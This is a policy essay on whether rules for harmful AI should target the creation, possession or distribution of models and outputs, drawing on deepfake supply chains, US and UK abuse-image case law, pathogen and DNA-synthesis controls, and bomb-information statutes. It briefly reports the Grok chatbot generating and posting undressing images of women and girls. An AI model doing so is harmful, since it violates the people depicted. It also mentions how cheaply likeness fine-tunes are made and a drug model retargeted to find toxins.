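# Should AI safety rules target the creation of harmful capabilities or their spread?

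## Creation, possession and distribution as points of control

Some laws on dangerous things forbid making them, others forbid possessing them, others forbid selling them or giving them away, and a few forbid all of these. Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice for harmful text or pictures that an AI model produces, models that somebody has altered for a harmful purpose, and models that developers let the public download.

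A rule's *control point* is the act it forbids, licenses or attaches conditions to. A *creation rule* governs making or adapting a thing, which for AI includes training a model and generating an output. A *possession rule* governs holding the thing, whether or not the holder uses it or passes it on. A *distribution rule* governs publishing, supplying or selling the thing, or giving others access to it.

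### One chain, five people

Suppose a developer trains a model that draws pictures and puts it online for download. Somebody else, the tuner, downloads it and trains it a little further to remove the clothes from people in photographs. A host stores the altered version on a website. A user downloads it, feeds in a photograph of a classmate, gets a nude picture and sends it to a friend, who posts it.

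| Person | Creates | Holds | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the model | the model | the model, by releasing it |
| Tuner | the altered version | the model and the altered version | the altered version, by uploading it |
| Host | nothing | the altered version | the altered version, to anyone who downloads it |
| User | the picture, by using the altered version | the altered version and the picture | the picture, to a friend |
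| Friend | nothing | the picture | the picture, to the public |

Distributing a model gives the next person in the supply chain the means to create something. The developer's release gives the tuner a model to tune, and the host's download gives the user a model to run. Using a model is the same act as creating an output. A law against "creating" undressing pictures therefore has to specify whose creation it means. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that several US states made it a crime to create such images without clearly defining who in the supply chain counts as a creator. On a broad reading, the developer, the tuner and the user all do.

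Most of this chain is visible on the anonymous forum 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board where people ask for sexual images of others, and identified 24,105 such AI-made pictures and videos. Freely downloadable models predominated, with the Stable Diffusion family accounting for 42.4% of the fully synthetic pictures and a model called Wan for 66.5% of the videos. The researchers also gathered working links to 4,216 altered models, 1,451 of which their publishers openly described as sexual. Many people who could not make the pictures themselves posted a photograph and a request, and a small group of skilled "providers" ran the models and posted the results. An offence of creating such pictures would cover the provider but not the person who asked, unless the law also covered requests.

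A single company can also control every stage of the chain. In late December 2025, users of X prompted Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls, and Grok posted the pictures in the comments on X. The same business supplied the model, ran it and published the output, while the user only typed a request. Restricting one route to a model leaves its other routes open. When X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, journalists found that free users could still reach the model through the Grok website and app, as Ding and colleagues recount.

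### Outputs, fine-tunes and weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, when an algorithm adjusts them each time the model gets one of an enormous number of examples wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars; the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. An *output* is what the model returns when someone runs it, such as a picture, a paragraph, computer code or a molecular design.

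A *fine-tune* is a version of an existing model that somebody has changed through further training, which takes much less computing power than the original training. For image models the usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on that the user loads alongside them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that, according to tutorials and model descriptions, making an add-on that reproduces one person's likeness takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Once somebody has made an undressing fine-tune, its users need only a single photograph of the target.

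"Hosting" covers two businesses here. A repository such as Hugging Face or Civitai, the host in the chain, stores model files for people to download. The provider of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on its own servers, receives requests and returns outputs. It can filter both, watch for abuse and close accounts. Such measures are *safeguards*, as are training a model to refuse harmful requests and removing dangerous material from its training data.

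A developer that releases the weights, making the model an *open-weight model*, gives up most of that control. According to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, outsiders can then customise the model beyond anything its developer planned and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer control or see what they do. The developer also cannot recall the files. Mistral AI, a French company, released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single party controls the supply.

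A customer can create a fine-tuned model without ever possessing it. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its servers without receiving the weights. A possession rule written with downloads in mind could miss these customers.

### Capability, artefact and information

A *capability* is something a model or a person can do, and how well. The *artefact* is the file that carries the capability, and the *information* is what somebody learns from the output. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a case that shows how easily the three can be separated. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, and changed it to reward toxicity. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical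 warfare agents such as VX. The program was the artefact, the list was the information, and the capability to produce such lists had been present in a medical research tool all along. Deleting the list would not remove the capability, and the list would still exist if only the program were deleted.

Capabilities can also spread from one model to another. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the trained model picks up some of the stronger model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this speeds the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights stay private. Some capabilities can therefore spread through a model's outputs even if a rule prevents the release of its weights.

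An English court has already had to draw these lines in a copyright case. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, under a rule on people who import, possess or sell an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty also had to show that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was such a copy (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court accepted in November 2025 that an article can be intangible, but found that the model contains no copies of the photographs because its weights are a product of patterns learned from them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

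The ruling does not settle questions outside copyright, because other statutes are worded differently. It does suggest that an old law on images may not cover new models, since a court may find that the weights contain no image. The form of access also matters. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably escape liability even if Getty won.

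### The forms a rule can take

After choosing which act to regulate, a legislator must choose how to regulate it. A criminal offence punishes the act after it happens. Its *mental element* is what a person must know, intend or suspect to be guilty. A licensing rule applies beforehand by requiring permission to act. *Export control*, for example, requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information to foreign places or people. When a government order or licence requirement stops speech before publication, lawyers call it a *prior restraint*.

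A safety duty allows an activity under certain conditions. For instance, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report that somebody posted it without consent. The Act also prohibits the posting itself. Liability after harm sets no conditions in advance, but lets the victim or the state sue if the activity causes harm.

American state laws on undressing images show how much a rule's wording affects what it covers. Ding and colleagues read 63 of these laws, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly address the people who supply the technology. Tennessee made it an offence to possess, distribute or produce software designed for making the prohibited material, so its law covers all three control points but depends on what the software was designed to do. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer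 of an image generator that somebody used for a deepfake, if it lacked reasonable safeguards. An undressing app that nobody has used yet could fall under only the Tennessee law, while a general-purpose generator that lacked safeguards and was used for a deepfake could fall under only the Arkansas one. Texas punishes the individual who creates the image and has an exception for providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software.

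In May 2026, Minnesota targeted the service by barring anyone who owns or controls a website or app from letting users digitally undress people with it. The same researchers read the law as not covering the underlying models. The UK and EU bans on purpose-built generators raise similar drafting problems.

Legislators need not choose a single form of rule or a single person to regulate. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) for spreading rules across several parties, as road safety law does. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule falls on whoever controls a particular decision. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its safeguards, while a car's safety features usually stay in the car.

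### Two questions for every control point

One test of a restriction is whether the harm caused by the restricted act justifies it. Posting a nude picture of a classmate harms her directly. Training a general image model harms nobody until other people make further choices, so a rule on training depends on predicting what those people will do, and it burdens everyone who would have used the model well. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" that runs from acquiring a capability, through the harm, to society's response. They expect restrictions on capabilities to be blunt, because whoever applies them at that stage knows least about what the user will do.

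They suggest a rough calculation, which starts by dividing the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The result is multiplied by how much likelier the restriction is to catch a misuse than a legitimate use. It is then multiplied by how much the restriction reduces the harm of the misuses it catches, relative to how much it reduces the value of the legitimate uses it catches. Suppose a model has 10,000 good uses worth 1 unit each and 100 misuses that do 50 units of harm each, a ratio of 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of the misuses and 2% of the good uses scores 0.5 × 40 = 20, because it prevents 4,000 units of harm and loses 200 units of benefit. Withdrawing the model blocks everything and scores 0.5, because it prevents 5,000 units of harm and loses 10,000 units of benefit. Nobody has such clean figures, least of all for a model that doesn't exist yet. Still, the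 calculation shows why a total ban suits a tool with hardly any good uses, such as an app built only to undress people in photos. It also shows why a ban is hard to defend for a general model unless the possible harm is enormous and no later control would prevent it.

*Can the act be detected and stopped?* Fine-tuning a model at home for 15 minutes leaves little evidence for the police to find. Uploading the result to a public repository is easy to see, but deletion may come too late. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual fine-tunes shared on the board came through a single archive, and that 63% of the models in that archive had disappeared from their original platform at least once but could still be downloaded. They conclude that repositories should focus on blocking harmful models before publication. That seems right for determined users, though removal from the well-known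 sites is still a real obstacle for casual ones.

How much an obstacle helps depends on the kind of harm. *Volume harm* grows with the number of people who use a capability, so reducing use reduces harm even if some copies survive. One malicious holder is enough to cause *single-holder harm*, so a rule that stops most people may achieve very little.

The act closest to the harm is often different from the act that is easiest to detect. A user who generates a harmful image at home is close to the harm but very hard to detect, while a training run on tens of thousands of chips is easy to detect but far removed from any particular victim.

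Older law offers tests for both questions, so it makes sense to start there. The law on abuse images helps identify which act does the harm. Weapons law and the law on dangerous knowledge deal with how much danger, and what intent, a government should have to prove. The history of encryption, copy protection and gun files shows which acts a state can detect and stop. The AI decisions can then start with outputs, which are closest to the harm, and move on to access to hosted models, to fine-tunes and tools made for harm, to the release of weights (the subject of the open-weight debate), and finally to training. The last step is to match each danger to the control point that suits it.

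## Identify which act does the harm: the law on abuse images

American courts have spent more than half a century deciding when a government may punish people for making, sharing or keeping sexual images. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pictures as well as words, and defendants have used it to challenge bans on each of these acts. Governments have had to defend each ban separately, so it is fairly clear which reasons support banning each act.

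The newest case concerns a man's AI-generated pictures of children who do not exist. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled on it on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, reached the decision by analyzing four Supreme Court rulings. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the whole opinion.

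The First Amendment does not protect *obscene* material. Under a 1973 test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Many judges now prefer the term *child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) to "child pornography", the phrase in the statutes. *Virtual* CSAM involves no real child.

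### Four Supreme Court rulings

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. Georgia argued that it was protecting people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court answered that the government has no business telling a man alone in his own house what to read or watch.

The right established in *Stanley* is narrow. In later cases the Court held that the right to keep an obscene film at home does not include a right to buy it, carry it across state lines or import it, even for private use. The justices in *Stanley* also allowed, in a footnote, that there might be "compelling reasons" to ban possession of particular materials.

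The Supreme Court gave reasons of that kind in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), though for a different act. The defendant had sold two films of young boys to an undercover officer. The Court held that states could punish such sales whether or not the films were obscene, because somebody has to abuse a child to make them. It reasoned that circulating the film, a permanent record of the abuse, hurts the child again, and that the money from sales gives people a motive to make more. Only the first of these harms comes from the sale itself, since the second is abuse that somebody else will commit later.

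*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court found the cases obviously different because Georgia had wanted to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such material. If fewer people keep these pictures, demand falls and abusers make fewer. The Court added that the pictures preserve a record of the abuse, and that evidence suggested offenders show them to other children to draw those children into sexual activity.

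These reasons all assume that the picture shows a real child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), explaining that *Ferber* was based on how the material was made, not on what it showed. No child was abused to make a virtual picture, so its circulation did not prolong a child's injury.

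The decision has two limits that matter for AI. The 1996 ban did not require the pictures to be obscene, so the Court never decided whether Congress could ban obscene virtual pictures. The Court also did not rule on "morphed" pictures, which are innocent photographs of real children that have been altered. It remarked that these affect real children's interests and are therefore closer to the images in *Ferber*. An AI deepfake of a real child would presumably count as a morphed picture.

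Congress answered in 2003 with a law that covers only obscene depictions of minors but applies even if the minor does not exist. One part punishes producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it with intent to distribute, and another punishes simple possession. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, call this a workaround. Their client was convicted over hand-drawn cartoons. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected his argument that the law requires a real minor, and in March 2026 they asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Their petition quotes a 2003 Senate report, which predicted that realistic virtual pictures would stay "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, so most abuse images would still show real children. Free image models that run on a home computer have since removed that cost.

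### United States v. Anderegg

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that expanded the range of images it could produce, and used text prompts to generate hundreds of realistic sexual pictures of children. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such pictures to a minor's account and explained how he made them. Police traced the account to Anderegg. The government concedes that none of the pictures in the case shows a real child. The appeal came before any trial, so the judges took the allegations as true.

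The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), contains four counts.

| Count | Act | Alleged dates | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing an obscene depiction of a minor | 20 October to 28 December 2023 | Stands |
| 2 | Distributing an obscene depiction of a minor | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| 3 | Transferring obscene matter to a person under 16 | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
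| 4 | Possessing an obscene depiction of a minor | 20 October 2023 to 22 February 2024 | Dismissed |

According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss both the production and the possession counts, claiming a right to produce and possess the images in his own home. The judge dismissed only the possession count, and the government appealed that dismissal. The Seventh Circuit therefore never ruled on whether the production count is constitutional.

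The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. The laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet, so in its view the charge concerned interstate commerce and not just what a man did at home. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce element is probably there to give Congress the power to legislate, and has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene pictures of adults. The judges found no such limit, because the 1969 ruling depended on where the man kept the films.

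The government then needed a reason strong enough to override the right. It offered four, but the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002.

One was grooming, meaning that offenders may use virtual pictures to persuade children to take part in sexual acts. The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images this way, and that realistic pictures may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of 2002. But they considered themselves bound by the rule that a government may not ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite future time.

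A related argument was that looking at such pictures makes sex with children seem normal to the viewer. The Supreme Court had left room for this argument in 2002, when it said the government would need to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse. The government brought no new evidence and largely repeated its brief from the earlier case. The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission had reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in "aggravating conduct", before the offence or alongside it. But in 2012 it had concluded that most research found viewing the material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences. The 43.9% figure covers people already convicted and cannot show which behaviour led to the other.

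The government also argued that banning virtual pictures would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court called this implausible, because if buyers saw the two as interchangeable, hardly anyone would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer picture would sell as well. This reasoning doesn't apply to buyers who care whether the child is real, and some may care a great deal. But banning virtual pictures would do little to reduce those buyers' demand for real ones, so the government's argument is weak either way.

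Its last argument was that if nobody can tell a generated picture from a photograph, someone with photographs of real abuse can claim that a computer made them, and police may spend their time searching for children who do not exist. The judges applied the 2002 ruling that a government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech, but they admitted to "some misgivings".

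The judges' misgivings seem justified, because the answer suits the 1996 law better than the present one. In 2002 the Court was protecting pictures that people could lawfully publish. Nobody has a right to publish an obscene picture, and the only lawful option is to keep it at home. The government pointed out that its newer law covers only obscene material, but the judges replied that its reasons were still the ones the Supreme Court had rejected. A lower court had little choice but to say so. The Supreme Court has more freedom. It could treat difficulty of proof as one of the "compelling reasons" in the *Stanley* footnote, for obscene material only, and leave the 2002 ruling in place for everything else.

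### The request for guidance

Judge Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which one of the other two judges joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee noted that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor warned that technology would soon make the ban on real abuse images all but impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas thought that if this happened, the government might gain a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful pictures.

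The concurrence raises a further point that the government had not argued. Law.co's text of the concurrence cites an article reporting that researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image models. If model builders want real abuse images to train on, the trade in virtual pictures could feed demand for real ones, and the reasoning of *Osborne* would apply again. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, a statement from a child-protection group, objects more broadly that nobody creates a generated picture "in a vacuum", because it depends on the images the model learned from.

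This argument supports a rule on the person who trains or tunes a model better than a rule on the person who looks at its output. Somebody who collects abuse images to fine-tune a model is using the record of real children's abuse and may well create demand for more. It is not obvious that downloading a finished general-purpose model does either, even if its training data accidentally included a few such images. The appeals court had no evidence on any of this, and the concurrence acknowledges that the record was too thin.

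Commentators have also called for the Supreme Court to step in. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the current scale of AI-made material warrants a fresh look at the 2002 reasoning. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the Court to clarify the law. By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a request for a rehearing or for Supreme Court review. The defence in a Wisconsin state prosecution is also relying on the home-possession argument, according to WTAQ, a local radio station.

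### The British approach

In the UK it is a crime to create, possess or distribute abuse images, including AI-generated ones. According to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the main statute, from 1978, covers any "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the child exists. This definition resembles the "appears to be" test that the US Supreme Court struck down. The images were already illegal before the 2026 Act, which adds an offence covering image generators adapted to make them.

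The factsheet gives several reasons for treating AI images as harmful. Many show real children, either existing victims or children the offender knows. Offenders use the images to groom and blackmail children. The images often depict the most severe kinds of abuse, and they make such abuse seem normal. Their number could also make it harder to identify real victims.

American courts could accept the point about real children, since the 2002 ruling does not cover morphed pictures. The two countries differ on wholly invented children, where the British case rests on indirect harms that the American courts found insufficient. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament can act on a plausible risk without proving a direct connection to abuse. The factsheet cites no study showing that possession of synthetic images leads to abuse, and on that point the British evidence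 looks no stronger than the American.

The factsheet has more evidence on the burden for investigators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. British police keep a database of known abuse images, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The scan finds only images that the police have already logged, so it misses both newly generated images and new photographs of real abuse. When an image is new, an investigator has to work out whether there is a child to rescue.

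A possession offence solves the courtroom part of this burden, because the defendant gains nothing by saying that the child is fake. The search part remains, because police still need to know whether the child is real. The offence reduces their work only if it deters people from making or keeping the pictures.

A narrower rule could also ease the courtroom problem, and the Senate report that Hall and Carpenter quote describes one from the same 2003 Act. Under that rule, the prosecution has to show only that the children in a picture look virtually indistinguishable from real minors. The defendant then has a complete defence if he can show that nobody used an actual minor to make it. The defendant therefore has to prove where the picture came from, which is easier for the person who generated it than for the police. The rule is harder on someone who received the picture from a stranger and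 doesn't know how it was made.

### When making and keeping happen on one laptop

In the older cases, one person filmed the abuse, another sold the film, and a customer took it home. Anderegg allegedly made and kept the images on a single laptop, so he had each one as soon as the model generated it. The production and possession counts in the indictment both begin on 20 October 2023, and both rely on equipment or software that crossed state lines.

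If the production count survives, the right to possess gives little protection to anyone who generates his own pictures, because the government can still punish him for making them. American law similarly lets a person keep an obscene film at home but forbids him to buy or import it. The 2003 law also punishes receiving such a picture, so someone who gets one from another person may be no safer than someone who makes one.

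The distinction still matters at trial. To prove possession, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly had the file. To prove production, the prosecutor must also show that the defendant made it, which may be impossible if the file's origin is unknown.

If a jury convicts Anderegg, he could object to the production count again, and he would have a serious argument. The Seventh Circuit held that *Stanley* depends on the place, which is the home, and he allegedly made the pictures there. It also held that the laptop's having crossed state lines did not defeat the right to possess, so the government could hardly rest the production count on that fact alone. Drawing an obscene picture in a notebook and showing it to nobody seems as private as watching an obscene film.

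On the other side, the Supreme Court wrote in *Stanley* of "mere possession" and has since refused to extend the right to any related act. Making a picture also creates something the maker can later send to others, as Anderegg allegedly did with earlier pictures. Given these precedents, the production count looks more likely than not to survive, though the reason has little to do with harm. Obscenity has no constitutional protection, and *Stanley* made an exception for keeping it at home. The government can punish production because no court has extended that exception, and it has not had to show that generating a picture of an invented child does more damage than keeping one.

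Legislators should be wary of reading *Anderegg* as support for creation rules in general. The case shows that a creation rule can cover conduct that a possession rule cannot, at least for now and in one part of the United States, but it doesn't show that the harm comes from creation. A creation rule does suit the technology better in one respect, since a person who can generate a picture at any time has little reason to store it.

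Where the model runs may also matter. A user who generates the same picture through a hosted model receives it from a company's server, perhaps in another state. A prosecutor could try to charge him with receiving it, and could investigate whether the company distributed it. No court in these cases has decided whether the legal protection of the private home covers a picture that arrives this way.

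### A checklist of justifications

The rulings and the British law give five reasons for restricting a dangerous thing. The easiest to defend are the harm caused by making it and the harm caused by circulating it, because the forbidden act itself injures someone. The other three depend on predictions about what people will do later or what the police will be unable to do, so they need separate evidence. A reason for restricting one act does not necessarily justify restricting another.

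| Justification | What a legislator should be able to show | Rules it best supports | Position for pictures of wholly invented children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the making | Somebody suffers injury when the thing comes into being, whatever happens to it afterwards | Creation | Absent when a person generates the picture; possibly present earlier, if somebody trained the model on real abuse images |
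| Harm in circulation | Each new copy or viewing injures an identifiable person | Distribution | Absent; present for altered pictures of a real child |
| Market demand | Buying or keeping the thing leads others to do harm in order to supply it | Distribution and possession | Rejected in the US in 2002 and 2026; demand for training images remains an open question |
| Risk from the holder | Having the thing makes the holder likelier to hurt someone, on direct evidence | Possession | Rejected in the US for lack of a direct connection; accepted in the UK |
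| Difficulty of proof | Harmless versions stop the police from catching harmful ones, and no narrower rule, such as a defence for the harmless kind, would be enough | Creation and possession | Rejected in the US, though two of the three *Anderegg* judges asked for guidance; avoided in the UK by a test of appearance |

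## Set the danger and intent to be proved: the law on weapons and dangerous knowledge

The Seventh Circuit would not let the government punish Anderegg for keeping pictures just because someone might hurt a child later. Weapons law routinely punishes people for this kind of risk. A man who keeps plague bacteria in his freezer can go to prison even if he has hurt nobody, because one careless or malicious act could kill a great many people.

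Dangerous knowledge is harder to classify. A bomb manual can help a murderer, but it is also speech, and chemists, novelists and bomb-disposal officers need some of the same facts. Lawmakers who restrict it must decide how much danger a prosecutor has to prove and what the accused must have known or intended.

### Pathogens

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, covers creation, possession and distribution. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and not to transfer them to anyone or help anyone make them. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. Whether a laboratory may grow a bacterium depends on its purpose, such as making a vaccine or a bomb, and the type and amount serve as evidence of that purpose.

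That suits a material with good and bad uses, but purpose is hard for outsiders to check. The treaty created no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining.

The Convention binds governments, which must then pass laws that bind people. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes, transfers or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can get life in prison, and the prosecutor must prove that purpose. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. For this offence, the prosecutor doesn't need to prove a plan. Under a 2004 law, knowingly making or possessing the smallpox virus without government authority carries at least 25 years, whatever the reason. Ignoring motive does little harm in this case because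 hardly anyone has a lawful use for smallpox, and the strict rule guards against an epidemic that a single holder could start.

Most dangerous germs have lawful users, and for these the US relies on licensing rules. These rules first covered distribution. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over his order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on transfers, and laboratories that shipped or received listed germs and toxins, known as *select agents*, had to register.

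A laboratory could keep such germs without telling anyone, as long as it did not send them elsewhere. In late 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Congress then extended the rules to possession. A laboratory must now register with one of two federal agencies before it holds any of several dozen select agents, and the FBI checks each person who will have access to them. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release.

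Licensing offers less protection against misuse by licence holders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from an Army microbiologist who worked with the bacterium lawfully. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested that conclusion.

### Physical scarcity and DNA orders

Possession rules work for germs largely because germs are hard to get. A sample usually has to come from another laboratory, and keeping it alive and using it takes equipment and skill. Few people lawfully need one, so registration burdens few people and inspectors can visit them all. Police can also end someone's possession by seizing the only sample.

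Nuclear material is scarcer still. Enriched uranium and plutonium come from large industrial plants, and a stolen speck doesn't multiply as bacteria do. Documents are harder for the police to control. They can be copied for free, a thief can take a copy without the owner noticing, and millions of people may have an innocent reason to read them.

While a developer keeps model weights on its own servers, a state can control them much as it controls uranium, by licensing and inspecting the few organisations that have them. Once the developer posts the weights for download, people can copy them like any document, and a rule on possession would have to cover everyone who can store a copy.

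Technology is also making germs less scarce. Companies now manufacture DNA to order from sequences that customers send as text, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that do the same. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If either check raises a concern, staff investigate and may refuse the order. Screening therefore happens at the step where information becomes material. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from a biosecurity funder, call synthetic DNA and its chemical relatives an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology.

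In the United States this screening was long voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The biosecurity experts quoted there broadly welcome the policy but list gaps. It applies only to federally funded researchers in the US. It covers new benchtop machines but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for making the policy work, has no assurance of enough funding.

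The funding condition leaves the largest gap. It gives an honest laboratory a reason to choose a careful supplier, but it places no duty on a private buyer, who is more likely to cause trouble than a university that could lose a grant. Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says such a law has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that suppliers abroad may adopt American conditions even without a treaty so that they can sell to American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand also have their own screening efforts.

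Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They want 90% of suppliers to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily. They also want it to be hard for a criminal to work out which suppliers might let an order through. 80% coverage would do much less to prevent single-holder harm if anyone could look up the other 20%.

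### Three laws on dangerous information

People can learn a fact without going through a supplier, so laws on dangerous information have to rely on definitions and on the accused's state of mind. Legislators have written these requirements differently in two American laws and one British law.

| Law | Acts it covers | What makes the information dangerous enough | What the accused must know or intend |
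|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | Mainly communicating or disclosing nuclear weapons data | It belongs to a category fixed by law | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will have that effect |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a US federal offence | Teaching, demonstrating or distributing | It concerns making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |
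| Section 58, UK Terrorism Act 2000 | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online | It is of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of having it and of what kind of information it is; a reasonable excuse is a defence |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers call such nuclear data "born secret". Even a weapon design worked out by a physicist with no government connection would be restricted data. The Act does not make it a crime to have the idea, so it is a rule about distribution that applies from the moment the information is created. The Act also lets the government ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance, which is a prior restraint.

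Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999, after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 had drawn attention to bomb manuals on the internet. A teacher can legally explain explosives to a chemistry class, but can get 20 years for giving the lesson in the hope that a pupil will blow up a courthouse. The law seems not to cover a person who posts instructions publicly, indifferent to the likelihood that a stranger will misuse them, because he does not intend a crime and knows of no particular reader who does.

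Intent is also hard to prove. Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist with a conviction for arson, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003 and answered a question about how he had made an incendiary device. Prosecutors charged him under section 842(p). The jurors could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty. Because he had answered a question in public, the two sides argued about what he hoped his listeners would do, and the evidence for that came largely from his politics and his past.

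Section 58 avoids this difficulty. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that prosecutors need not show any terrorist purpose. The judges limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. A train timetable does not count, even though a bomber might find one useful. If the accused offers evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. Since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as possible excuses.

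British police can therefore arrest somebody who has gathered bomb manuals even if he has no plan yet, or they cannot yet prove one. But innocent people may have to explain themselves to a jury. Josh Walker, who had fought against Islamic State alongside Kurdish forces in Syria, stood trial in 2017 for having a well-known bomb manual. He said he had printed it for a student role-playing game, and the jury acquitted him. An American court would probably strike down a law like section 58, since *Stanley* protects the possession of even obscene films at home, and most of this material is not obscene.

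### The hydrogen bomb article

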